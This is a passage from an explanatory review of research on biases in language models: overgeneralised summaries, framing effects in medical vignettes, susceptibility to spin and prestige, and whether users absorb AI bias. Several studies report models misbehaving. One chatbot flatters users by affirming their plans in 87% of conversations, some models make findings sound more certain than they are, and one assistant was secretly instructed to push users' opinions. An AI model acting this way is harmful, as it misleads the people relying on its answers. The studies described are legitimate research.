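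The harm a generic does also depends on who reads it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people, along with ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, to rate 18 research conclusions in different wordings. One rating was for how broadly the conclusion applied, on a 5-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Biomedical researchers rated generics about half a point lower than laypeople did. ChatGPT-5 rated them a quarter of a point higher than laypeople, and DeepSeek half a point higher, so both models were further from the researchers than laypeople were. A scientist may therefore write "statins reduce the risk of heart attacks" with a narrower meaning in mind than the public will give it.

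The team also asked how best to report a significant finding of medium size. Of the people surveyed, 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and 6% chose the bare "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare version in 52% of runs, often on the grounds that it was direct and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek, like people, mostly chose "This study suggests". These are survey answers, not summaries, but they show that a model newer than those in the 2025 study could still favour the broadest wording.

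### Results from newer models

Grawitch tried the three requests from the 2025 study on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the study itself as the text. The models did not reliably produce the same generalisations. He points out that a test with one article is only an anecdote.

Belem and colleagues tested newer models on a larger scale, but measured changes in certainty rather than scope. They had GPT-5.4 mini compare each rewritten sentence with its original, without being told which was which. Its judgements matched the average view of 129 people better than a typical individual's did. Among the most capable models, GPT-5.4 changed the certainty in 46% of its newspaper versions, Claude Opus 4.7 in 56% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70%. Gemini mostly made findings sound more certain, while GPT-5.4 lowered the certainty about twice as often as it raised it.

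By the same measure, real news reports of the same findings changed the certainty in only 24% of cases. This suggests the models did more than copy journalists' habits, but the journalists were writing whole articles with other aims, not rewriting single sentences on request. The sources may be changing too. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words in machine-learning abstracts fell by 22.8% after language models came into wide use. One reason might be that authors use models to edit their abstracts, though a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes in the field.

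*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries of novels, news, scientific papers, research videos and European laws with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Raters who did not know which summaries were human ranked the human summary above any given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. They found the human summaries more informative and faithful, but those by GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent.

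The results for scientific papers are less one-sided. When automatic checkers accepted only claims they could find in the paper, the five models scored between 0.72 and 0.75 out of 1, and the human summaries 0.69. The human summaries included background for lay readers, and their scores rose once the checkers could also use outside sources. The prompt told the models to keep hedges and not to strengthen claims, so the result does not show how the models summarise without such instructions.

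Specialists did not clearly outperform the best model in a smaller test on headache medicine. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), Lozano, Ihara and colleagues had ten specialists each write a short review answering one clinical question. Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 answered the same questions using abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research. The specialists then rated one another's texts and the models', without knowing who had written them:

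| Average score out of 10 | Specialists | Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.14 | 9.12 | 8.16 | 8.56 |
| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 | 8.26 | 7.86 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 | 6.60 | 6.12 |

None of the differences between the specialists and Sonnet was statistically significant, though with only ten questions the study could easily have missed a real one. GPT-4o scored significantly lower than the specialists on all three measures. All three models are old by late 2026.

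### What survives when a model retells a story

Summarising a summary resembles a transmission chain, a method psychologists have used for decades to study people. One person reads a story and retells it to the next, who retells it again, and researchers record what survives. In 2023, Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield tested an early version of ChatGPT this way, using material from earlier experiments on people. The model tended to keep the same kinds of content that people keep: social information, negative events, threats, details that fit gender stereotypes, and creatures that break the rules of biology. In a summary of a drug trial, the same preference could keep an alarming side effect and drop the reassuring figure beside it, although Acerbi and Stubbersfield tested only stories. Their experiments show that the model's bias runs in the same direction as people's, but do not establish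 that it is larger.

Belem and colleagues ran a similar chain with newer models, each of which paraphrased its own output up to five times. For scientific findings, nearly all the change in certainty came in the first paraphrase, but for sentences from radiology reports, the change grew with further paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. These sentences contained about three times as many hedging words as the scientific findings, so each paraphrase had more of them to remove. A hospital would be running such a chain if it used a model to shorten a report, then to write a letter from the short version, and then to simplify the letter.

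### Diagnosis and treatment decisions

*Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, November 2025) describes an experiment from the journal *NEJM AI* that found larger biases in a model than in doctors. Wang and Redelmeier ran the experiment for *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence* (2024), testing GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which OpenAI and Google have long since replaced.

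They wrote ten clinical vignettes, each aimed at one bias and each in two versions with the same medical facts. The models answered as 500 imaginary clinicians who differed in specialty, experience, gender and location. GPT-4 showed a bias in nine of the ten vignettes:

- **Framing:** it recommended lung cancer surgery in 75% of answers when the vignette gave survival rates, and in 12% when it gave the equivalent death rates.
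- **Order of information:** it listed a blood clot in the lung as a possible diagnosis in every answer when the case began with the patient coughing up blood, but in only 26% when the case began with a history of chronic lung disease.
- **Hindsight:** it judged a treatment inappropriate in 85% of answers when the patient did badly, and in none when the patient did well.

The exception was base-rate neglect, the failure to allow for how common a disease is. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also gives a false alarm in 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the test will flag the one who is ill and about 50 who are not, so someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease. Many doctors give a far higher figure. GPT-4 calculated the chance correctly about 93% of the time, whether the disease was common or rare. In the general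 vignettes, too, models did best on questions with a calculable answer.

Gemini, by contrast, showed no framing effect in the surgery vignette. In a vignette about pressure to order a test, the pressure made Gemini less likely to order it, whereas doctors become more likely to. The invented clinicians' characteristics made no significant difference to GPT-4's biases, so asking the model to answer as an experienced specialist did not reduce them.

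The gap between the two framings was 63 percentage points for GPT-4 and 34 for doctors, but the doctors' figure comes from earlier studies that used a similar vignette, not the same one. The percentages may also exaggerate the difference because, as with GPT-4o's essays on Putin, repeated runs of one model vary less than a group of people. If GPT-4 is close to undecided about surgery, a small push from the wording can change most of its 500 answers, while the same push would sway only the doctors who were nearly undecided. GPT-4 was clearly inconsistent, but the experiment cannot show that the wording influenced it twice as strongly as it influences a doctor.

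A biased model can still be better than doctors at diagnosis. A digest for clinicians by NEJM (2024) describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through six complex cases with standard references, and some also had GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 did not improve the doctors' diagnoses, but GPT-4 alone outperformed them. A model can reach the right diagnosis in most cases and still change its advice when someone rewrites the case. Kraishan also found framing effects in newer models, but in management decisions rather than medical cases.

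### Rating the same trial in two wordings

Research ratings allow a fairer comparison, because people and models have scored the same abstracts. In medical research, "spin" is reporting that makes a treatment sound better than the results justify. In 2014, Isabelle Boutron and colleagues took 30 abstracts that presented a cancer treatment favourably even though the trial had found no significant benefit on its main outcomes. They rewrote each without the spin and asked cancer experts to rate the trials. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, gave the same 60 abstracts and questions to 22 models.

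In one pair of abstracts, a breast cancer drug delayed the disease no better than its rival (p = 0.43). The conclusion in the original abstract was that the drug was "at least as effective", while in the version rewritten without spin it was "not more effective". On a scale from 0 to 10, experts rated the treatments' benefit 0.71 points higher on average when the abstract contained spin. The models' ratings rose by 3.38 points on average, and all 22 models were more affected than the experts.

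The models could often recognise spin when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly classified 97% of the abstracts, but its ratings still moved more than the experts' did. The models also kept the spin when they rewrote the abstracts in plain language, so a faithful summary would pass on its source's exaggeration. Differences in wording and content partly explain the size of the gap. The abstracts rewritten to remove spin stated outright that the treatment was no better, and the example above also added results that the original had left out. A model that simply accepted the stated conclusion would therefore change its rating sharply between versions. It would still be failing to judge the evidence, since the main result was the same in both. The newest models tested were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, so the comparison is out of date.

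### Famous names and institutions

People favour prestigious authors. In *Nobel and novice* (2022), Jürgen Huber and colleagues sent reviewers a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior colleague. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the junior author's name.

Prestige can also bias language models when they rate research. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn et al., 2025) varied the author names and affiliations on economics papers and collected 27,090 evaluations from a language model. The model distinguished strong papers from weak ones, but it also favoured prominent institutions, famous economists and men. *Prestige over merit* (Howell et al., 2025) ran a similar experiment with papers from the physical, biological and social sciences.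 The model was significantly more likely to reject the same paper when it carried the name of a less prestigious institution, although its quality scores differed only modestly. An editor who looked only at the quality scores would therefore underestimate the bias in the decisions.

These experiments used different papers and scales from Huber's, so they cannot show whether names influence models more than people. They also predate the current models. Prestige can act like availability bias, since famous universities appear beside successful papers far more often in the training text. But prestige can also be a reasonable clue when a reviewer has little other information, and relying on it is an error mainly when the reviewer has the whole paper to judge.

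Less is known about other features of a paper. Rui Ye and colleagues reported in *Are We There Yet?* (2024) that models sometimes rated an incomplete paper higher than the full version, so a high score does not guarantee that the model considered all the content. The closest evidence on age is the experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, in which the models' preferences did not follow the invented years, but those models were choosing papers to cite, not scoring them.

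### Judging whether an idea is new

Reviewers must also decide what a paper adds to earlier work. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) tested recent models on this in November 2026. He took 40 research questions from newly accepted conference papers that the models could not have seen in training, and kept those papers out of the search results. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered whether anyone had studied each question, both in an ordinary reply to a researcher and with a bare yes or no.

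GPT-6 Astra correctly answered "no" for 98% of the questions, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary replies. In the rest, it usually described the question as partly studied or said that related work had mostly answered it. All six models showed a gap of at least 30 percentage points between the two rates. In a separate comparison of 22 models, the gap tended to be larger in more capable ones. The models were much clearer when earlier papers had answered a question, correctly saying so in 88% to 100% of ordinary replies.

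Some of this caution may be justified. Reviewers accept papers that are new enough, and a question can be open even though closely related work exists. But the models also misdescribed that work. On these 40 questions, they cited 43 papers as answering nearly all of a question, but a check found several important differences for 34 of them. When asked to check the papers separately, the models rejected 31 of those 34 claims.

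The replies depended heavily on the single most similar paper. On a second set of open questions, Zyskind replaced that paper with one on the same general topic, and the share of hedged replies fell from 61% to 33%. The change had less effect when the model remembered the missing paper. Without the paper, 81% of the replies that named it anyway were hedged, compared with 17% of the others. This looks like availability bias, because a paper the model easily recalls makes the question seem more thoroughly studied than it is. Zyskind did not give the task to people, so human reviewers might show the same bias.

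### Which errors a specialist would notice

The headache specialists correctly picked out the human text from a set of four in 32 of 50 attempts, where guessing would have given about 12. In half of their 18 mistakes, they chose a text by Sonnet. Several identified a model by an obvious slip, such as calling its own answer a systematic review, and others recognised a colleague by typing errors. They also valued drug doses, well-chosen references and clinical judgement, so specialists are likely to notice when these are missing from a summary in their own field.

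Errors about a particular study are harder to catch. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues asked their five models to write an abstract of their own paper and found eight mistakes. Claude named the wrong measure of agreement between raters and counted eight linguistic measures instead of seven. GPT-5.4 wrote that Claude had come closest to the human summaries, when GPT-5.4 itself had. These mistakes are all plausible, and a specialist who had not read the paper would have no reason to doubt them. Widened claims pose a similar problem. The biomedical researchers who rated generics lower than laypeople did would probably discount "dulaglutide is effective", but they could not tell from it that the trial had lasted 26 weeks. In the novelty test, by contrast, a specialist who knew the cited paper could see at once that it had not answered her question.

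The effects of framing and prestige are the hardest to detect in a model's output. A recommendation for surgery may be well argued and medically sound without showing that the model would have advised against the operation if the same figures had been given as death rates instead of survival rates. Even when the distortion is visible in the text, expertise only partly protects readers from it. In Boutron's study, cancer experts rated trials reported with spin as less rigorous and less important than the same trials reported without it, but still rated the treatments as more beneficial.

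## Whether people take over a model's biases

A reader who misses an error in a model's answer may learn it and repeat it in later work. In 2023, the psychologist Celeste Kidd and the AI researcher Abeba Birhane argued that errors and biases people pick up from models would be hard to unlearn.

The argument starts from how people learn from one another. People form stronger beliefs when a source seems confident and knowledgeable. Human speakers reveal doubt by pausing, correcting themselves or saying "I think", but a model usually writes a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. People also believe a false statement more firmly the more often they encounter it, even when it contradicts something they already know.

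People usually ask a chatbot something when they are unsure, which is also when their beliefs are easiest to change. Once they have an answer, their curiosity fades and they give later evidence less weight. If a developer later fixes the model, the people who accepted its wrong answer will already have stopped looking for a better one.

In Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, Kidd adds that people may give AI more authority than other sources, partly because companies often market it as drawing on the sum of human knowledge. Most of the research behind the argument is about how people learn from each other or from false statements in general. It gives good reason to expect chatbots to have lasting effects, but it doesn't measure those effects.

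### Following advice, uptake and carry-over

Suppose an ecologist screens papers with a model that unfairly marks down studies from small journals. If she rejects a paper because the model recommends rejecting it, her own opinion of small journals may not have changed. Uptake is a shift in her own judgement towards the model's bias, which she would show by marking such papers down before seeing the model's recommendation. Carry-over is uptake that persists when she works without the model.

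To detect uptake, researchers must record what people think about a case before showing them the model's advice on it. To detect carry-over, they must take the model away and give people new cases. The difference matters in practice because correcting the model solves the problem if people only follow its advice, but carry-over would spread the bias to work done without a model.

### Diagnostic errors that remained without the AI

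In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested for carry-over with a simulated diagnosis task. Participants saw images made of 2,500 cells in two colours, presented as tissue samples, and decided whether each patient had an invented disease. For half of the participants, a sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive, and for the other half the rule was reversed. Some participants also saw a "positive" or "negative" label above each image and believed it came from an AI system.

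The labels were right for 50 of the 60 samples and wrong for all ten with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. These ten were harder than most, but people working alone misclassified only about 6% of them.

In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who saw the labels misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten samples, compared with 0.69 for the others. The label was on the screen when they answered, so this result shows only that people followed advice. The second and third experiments, with 199 and 197 adults recruited online, also included a phase without the AI. In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) later gave the task to 86 first-year and third-year medical students. The table shows how often people misclassified the 40/60 samples.

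| | With the AI | After its removal | People who had not used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 (2023) | 35% | 18% | 5–6% |
| Experiment 3 (2023) | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| Medical students (2025) | 35% | 26% | 1% |

Subtracting the errors that people make without the AI gives a rough measure of how much of its effect persists after it is removed. In Experiment 2, the AI raised the error rate by 29 percentage points while people were using it, and the rate was still 13 points higher after it was removed, so a little under half of the added error persisted. The share was nearly nine tenths in Experiment 3 and about three quarters among the medical students.

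Participants also extended the error to cases the AI had never labelled. The phase without the AI included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the rule could not classify. The medical students who had used the AI put 76% of these in the category that the AI had wrongly given to the 40/60 samples, compared with 39% for the other students. Vicente and Matute suggest that errors may carry over because people learned a new rule from the labels, or because they were slow to go back to looking carefully. The answers on the evenly divided samples fit the first explanation better, because careless guessing would not favour one category so strongly.

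Practising the task first and noticing the AI's mistakes did little to protect people from its bias. Half of the participants in Experiment 3 did the task alone first and misclassified 7% of the 40/60 samples, but their error rate rose to 37% once they saw the AI's labels. About 81% of all participants in the experiment said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice.

The medical students had some reason to trust the labels over their own judgement on close cases, since they received no feedback on their answers and the system was right five times in six. Doctors sometimes find out later whether a diagnosis was correct, which could weaken this kind of bias. Learning from the labels can also help. Once the AI was removed, the students who had used it made slightly fewer errors than the others on the samples it had labelled correctly.

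The AI in these experiments was fictitious and gave one-word advice, so participants had no conversation with it and read no fluent text. Vicente and Matute write that biased recommendations can influence people in the long term, but the unassisted samples came immediately after the assisted ones, so the experiments cannot show how much of the influence remains after a week. Joseph Kvedar, a professor of dermatology at Harvard Medical School, told Scientific American that the 2023 study's design was "almost flawless" as a psychological experiment, but that the study has very limited implications for doctors because it tested neither trained professionals nor approved diagnostic software.

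### A bias passed from people to an AI and back

Marin-Llobet and colleagues expect a feedback loop in which models learn a bias from people and return it stronger. Glickman and Sharot (2024) built one round of such a loop in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time.

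The researchers then trained an image-classifying neural network on these answers. A new group of 50 people did the task alone, then alongside the network. In each trial they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could change theirs. In a parallel chain, people took the network's place. They studied the first group's answers and then judged new faces, and another 50 people did the task alongside them.

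| Share of "more sad" answers | Network in the middle | People in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Network or people who learned from the first group | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| Last group, working alone | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| Last group, alongside a partner | 56.3% | 51.5% |

The last row counts only the answers people gave before seeing their partner's, so it measures whether they took over the bias themselves rather than just followed their partner's advice. Among people partnered with the network, the share rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. The small rise among people with human partners was not statistically significant.

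The network amplified the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. If labels contain no information about the faces but are "sad" 53% of the time, a program that always answers "sad" will match 53% of them, and no other rule will do better. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on labels like these, it classified every set of faces as sad. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same small bias toward "sad", its bias stayed at 3 percentage points. This fits the earlier conjecture about human raters' mild preferences, though a result from an image classifier may not apply to a language model.

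The two chains do not show that people learn more readily from a machine than from an equally biased person, because the network had a much stronger bias to pass on. It was probably also more consistent, since the human partner's answers came from many different people. To separate the effect of the answers from the effect of their supposed source, Glickman and Sharot gave two more groups false descriptions of their partner.

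| Partner's answers came from | Participants believed they came from | Changed their answer after a disagreement | "More sad" answers in the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 61.4% |
| Network | A person | 17% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 32% | 54.6% |

When human answers were correctly described as human, people changed their own answer after 11% of disagreements. Describing the same answers as AI-generated nearly tripled that rate. Uptake over time depended on both the answers themselves and whether they were described as human or AI-generated.

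A second task gave a rough estimate of how much of an algorithm's bias people absorb. Participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving right, and an algorithm overestimated it by 25 percentage points on average. They saw its answer only after giving their own, but their estimates still rose by about 2 points. In a longer follow-up with only the biased algorithm, estimates rose by 5 points, or a fifth of the algorithm's bias. An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was the same.

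The last experiment used a real image generator, Stable Diffusion. When the researchers asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. After viewing these pictures, participants chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32% before. The choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns did not change significantly. The pictures were no longer on screen when participants made the second set of choices, so the effect lasted at least briefly after viewing. None of the experiments used conversation or written answers, and Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the effects lasted.

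### Hiring decisions

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, the hiring experiment that proponents of amplification cite, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct a biased recommendation when they have the final decision. The 528 participants each had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates. Four candidates were qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

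Without AI, participants favoured the white candidates in 49% of choices for high-status jobs. Wilson and colleagues also tested the effect of simulated AI recommendations. The moderately biased ones matched racial preferences that the team had measured in three real language models. For high-status jobs, these recommendations favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time. The most biased recommendations included every candidate from one group and nobody else. Participants favoured white candidates 90% of the time when only those candidates were recommended, and non-white candidates 91% of the time when only they were recommended. For low-status jobs, both figures were about 85%.

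Up to about 90% of participants' choices favoured the same group as the AI, but only when its bias was extreme. Participants may also have had little reason to resist. The researchers had matched the four qualified candidates closely, so participants could use a recommendation to break a tie with no obvious downside. A stricter test would have the system recommend someone clearly worse. Still, in some conditions even participants who rated the recommendations as poor moved towards them, so low trust did not always protect them from the AI's bias.

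The experiment by Wilson and colleagues measured only whether participants followed the AI's advice. Participants always made their choice without AI first, so the researchers could not check whether the bias persisted after they stopped using the AI. Participants also did not converse with the system.

### Longer explanations and greater confidence

Studies that use one-word labels or simple recommendations cannot test Kidd and Birhane's point about fluent, confident wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied such wording in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They asked 301 people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was right. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all since replaced. The researchers also recorded the probability that each model assigned internally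 to its answer.

For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right answer only about 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained information about the models' reliability that their explanations did not convey.

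Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, a typical long version had 115 words and a typical short one had 34, while the briefest version gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated the right answer higher than the wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with the briefest version.

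People's confidence also fell sharply when an explanation began with "I am not sure". This supports Kidd and Birhane's claim that signs of doubt affect what people believe. Written answers can include such signs, so the problem lies in how models usually write, not in text itself.

Most participants knew little about the subjects, which helps explain their reliance on the models. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A specialist could probably overrule the model more successfully. Participants read fluent explanations but could not reply to them. The experiment measured belief in particular answers, not a change in how people judged later questions.

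### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Experiments on writing assistants come closer to testing whether people take over views from a model's text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone, and the others used an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

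People who used an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in a given sentence. They wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, so copying doesn't fully explain this. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Attitudes shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, less than half of the shift in the posts themselves (about 0.5). People therefore adopted some of the opinions they wrote with the assistant, though much of what they wrote did not become their own view.

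People rarely noticed the assistant's bias when they shared it. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), a smaller study of film reviews, writers whose opinions closely matched the system's recognised its bias only after the researchers pointed it out. Scientists may likewise be least likely to notice a model's bias towards a hypothesis they already favour.

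*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, reports two later experiments with 2,582 people and a better baseline. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, participants in the first experiment wrote about standardised testing with suggestions from GPT-3.5. Their attitudes were nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position on a 5-point scale than those of people who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect, so the information alone does not explain the shift.

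In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks before the task. Participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking, some with suggestions from GPT-4. The attitudes of those who received suggestions again moved towards the assistant's position, while the control group's did not change. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

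The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants in the first experiment who accepted no suggested words. Seeing the suggestions may be enough to cause it, but these people chose to reject them and may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the cause. People may have adjusted their attitudes to fit what they had written, or the assistant's arguments may have come to mind more easily afterwards. The second explanation would be a form of availability bias in the user, caused by the model. *Reactive Writers* (2026) supports it to some extent. In that study, suggestions drew writers' attention to a particular framing, which influenced what they thought of next, and writers adapted the AI's ideas to their own tone and experiences. The researchers note that their work is not strictly causal.

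All these assistants produced fluent text, but people did not converse with them. In the survey experiments, people gave their opinions after they finished writing, which suggests that the effect lasts at least briefly, though how long is unknown. The assistants were also more slanted than an ordinary assistant usually is. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported its assigned side.

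### A trusted chatbot that did not change donations

The strongest contrary evidence comes from a study of live conversations, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers entered participants in a lottery for £97, asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation, and promised to carry out the winner's decision. Participants discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or decided without advice. The 572 participants included the human advisers.

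People rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations or more on each measure. It was also more sycophantic, affirming the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. Kidd and Birhane's argument implies that a source people trust this much should have had a considerable effect.

The average donation was £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the experiment does not rule out an effect. People who talked to the chatbot gave £4.60 less on average than those without advice, with a 95% interval from about £10 less to £1 more. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were 2.4 times as likely if the chatbot had no effect as if it had one, which is weak evidence for no effect. The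 evidence that the chatbot and human advisers had the same effect was somewhat stronger, with the data 5.2 times as likely as if their effects differed.

The chatbot's advice explains part of the result. When the researchers asked the model the donation question directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. Maier and colleagues think the model accommodated the user's perspective. Its advice therefore showed little of the extreme preference that could have influenced users.

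This weakens the case for applying vignette results directly to users. Three of the researchers, Maier, Cheung and Lieder, had earlier found that models preferred inaction more strongly than people did in moral dilemmas. A person who asks a model for advice on such a dilemma may not see that preference at full strength, because the model adapts to what she says. But a model that moves towards a user's opinion can also leave her own bias unchallenged. A comparison of average donations would miss this if some people became more generous and others less so.

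Donations may also be harder to influence than judgements of evidence, because people know whether they want to keep the money. What they said they would give before the conversation strongly predicted what they gave. The participants in Vicente and Matute's study had no prior preference about coloured cells.

Conversation can also move beliefs towards the evidence. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues found that dialogue with a language model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. This is evidence that conversations with models can have more than a small effect on beliefs, and that the effect can be beneficial. Similarly, Glickman and Sharot found that an accurate algorithm made people's own judgements more accurate. In both cases, the content people received mattered, not just the fact that it came from a machine.

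### Evidence on clinicians and scientists

Some studies show that even clinicians can be misled by bad AI advice. Vicente and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Maia Jacobs and colleagues in which incorrect AI recommendations made specialists less accurate when choosing antidepressants. In a 2022 experiment by Hammaad Adam and colleagues, which Vicente and Matute describe, biased recommendations strongly influenced how both experts and non-experts responded to mental health emergencies, although their decisions were unbiased without the advice.

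The evidence that clinicians take over a model's biases is weaker. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe that the clinicians had guessed which criteria the model relied on and adopted them, but a case study cannot easily rule out other reasons for the change. If their explanation is right, the same effect would be useful when the model's criteria are good.

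None of these experiments asked working scientists to judge evidence in their own field. They also did not test whether people take over a model's preference for famous papers, its failure to allow for missing studies or its tendency to test a hypothesis with cases that fit it. The number game with GPT-5.1 came closest, but it measured people's beliefs only while the chatbot was still supplying examples.

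Scientists may be more or less susceptible to a model's biases than the people in these studies. They know their subject, unlike most of the participants who relied on GPT-3.5's explanations, and they can check a claim against the original paper. But they may use the same model every day for years, while most of these experiments exposed people to AI for less than an hour. Feedback in research can also be slow. A biologist who overlooks unpublished trials may not learn of the mistake until someone fails to repeat the result.

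A direct test would randomly assign scientists to work for several weeks with an ordinary model, a model that tends to leave out null results, or a human colleague who leaves out the same results. Comparing each scientist's judgements before and after seeing the advice would measure how far they adopted it. Giving everyone new evidence to assess alone a month later would measure whether any bias persisted. The group with the human colleague is essential for comparison because scientists also learn some of their biases from one another.

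## Which remedies reduce the bias

A user can try to counter a model's bias by rewording the prompt or treating the answer more cautiously, while a developer can change the model itself. Rewording takes almost no effort, and researchers have tried many versions of it. The results range from large improvements to new errors, depending on the bias, the model and the instruction.

### Two instructions borrowed from psychology

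In Wason's number task, models mostly tested triples that fitted their own guesses. Jhaveri and colleagues repeated the task with two instructions that psychologists had developed to help people with the same problem.

In Dual-Goal, a method Maggie Gale and Linden Ball studied in people in 2006, the model looks for two rules instead of one. The prompt labels triples that fit the hidden rule "DAX" and all others "MED", and the model must describe both groups. A triple that breaks the model's guess then counts as an example of MED rather than a failure, which gives the model a reason to try one.

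Think-in-Opposites comes from a 2023 study by Erika Branchini and colleagues. The model picks one feature of an example and tests a triple with the opposite feature. Given 12, −36, −36, where the last two numbers are equal, it might test 12, −36, 8. If that triple also fits the hidden rule, the rule doesn't require the last two numbers to be equal.

Jhaveri and colleagues report that the instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. That average covers only the six models that reasoned before answering. The five without reasoning did much less well:

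| Average share of games solved | Standard prompt | Dual-Goal | Think-in-Opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models with reasoning | 42% | 57% | 55% |
| Five models without reasoning | 19% | 13% | 25% |

Without reasoning, the models wrote fewer than 25 tokens per turn on average, which may have left too little room to apply a complicated instruction. Dual-Goal lowered Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 10% in this mode. Its remaining successes were all correct first guesses, so it never found a rule by testing.

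Longer reasoning explains only part of the gain in the other group. Qwen3-8B wrote about twice as much per turn with Dual-Goal as with the standard prompt. But Qwen3-14B wrote almost the same amount with both prompts, and its success rate still rose from 34% to 58%.

Dual-Goal helped most with rules about sign, such as "all positive". The reasoning models' average success on these rose from 14% to 72%, compared with 26% for Think-in-Opposites. A model has to think about negative numbers to describe the MED group for "all positive", which might explain the difference. Dual-Goal lowered average success from 65% to 57% on rules about properties such as being prime. These figures are approximate because the paper's breakdown by type of rule does not add up exactly to its overall results.

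The Think-in-Opposites prompt also told models to "test triples that both confirm and contradict your current idea", so the experiment cannot separate the effect of looking for opposites from that of a direct request to challenge the guess. In the blicket game, an adapted version of the prompt raised average success from 52% to 62% for reasoning models but left it at about 44% for the others. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

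### Other changes to the prompt

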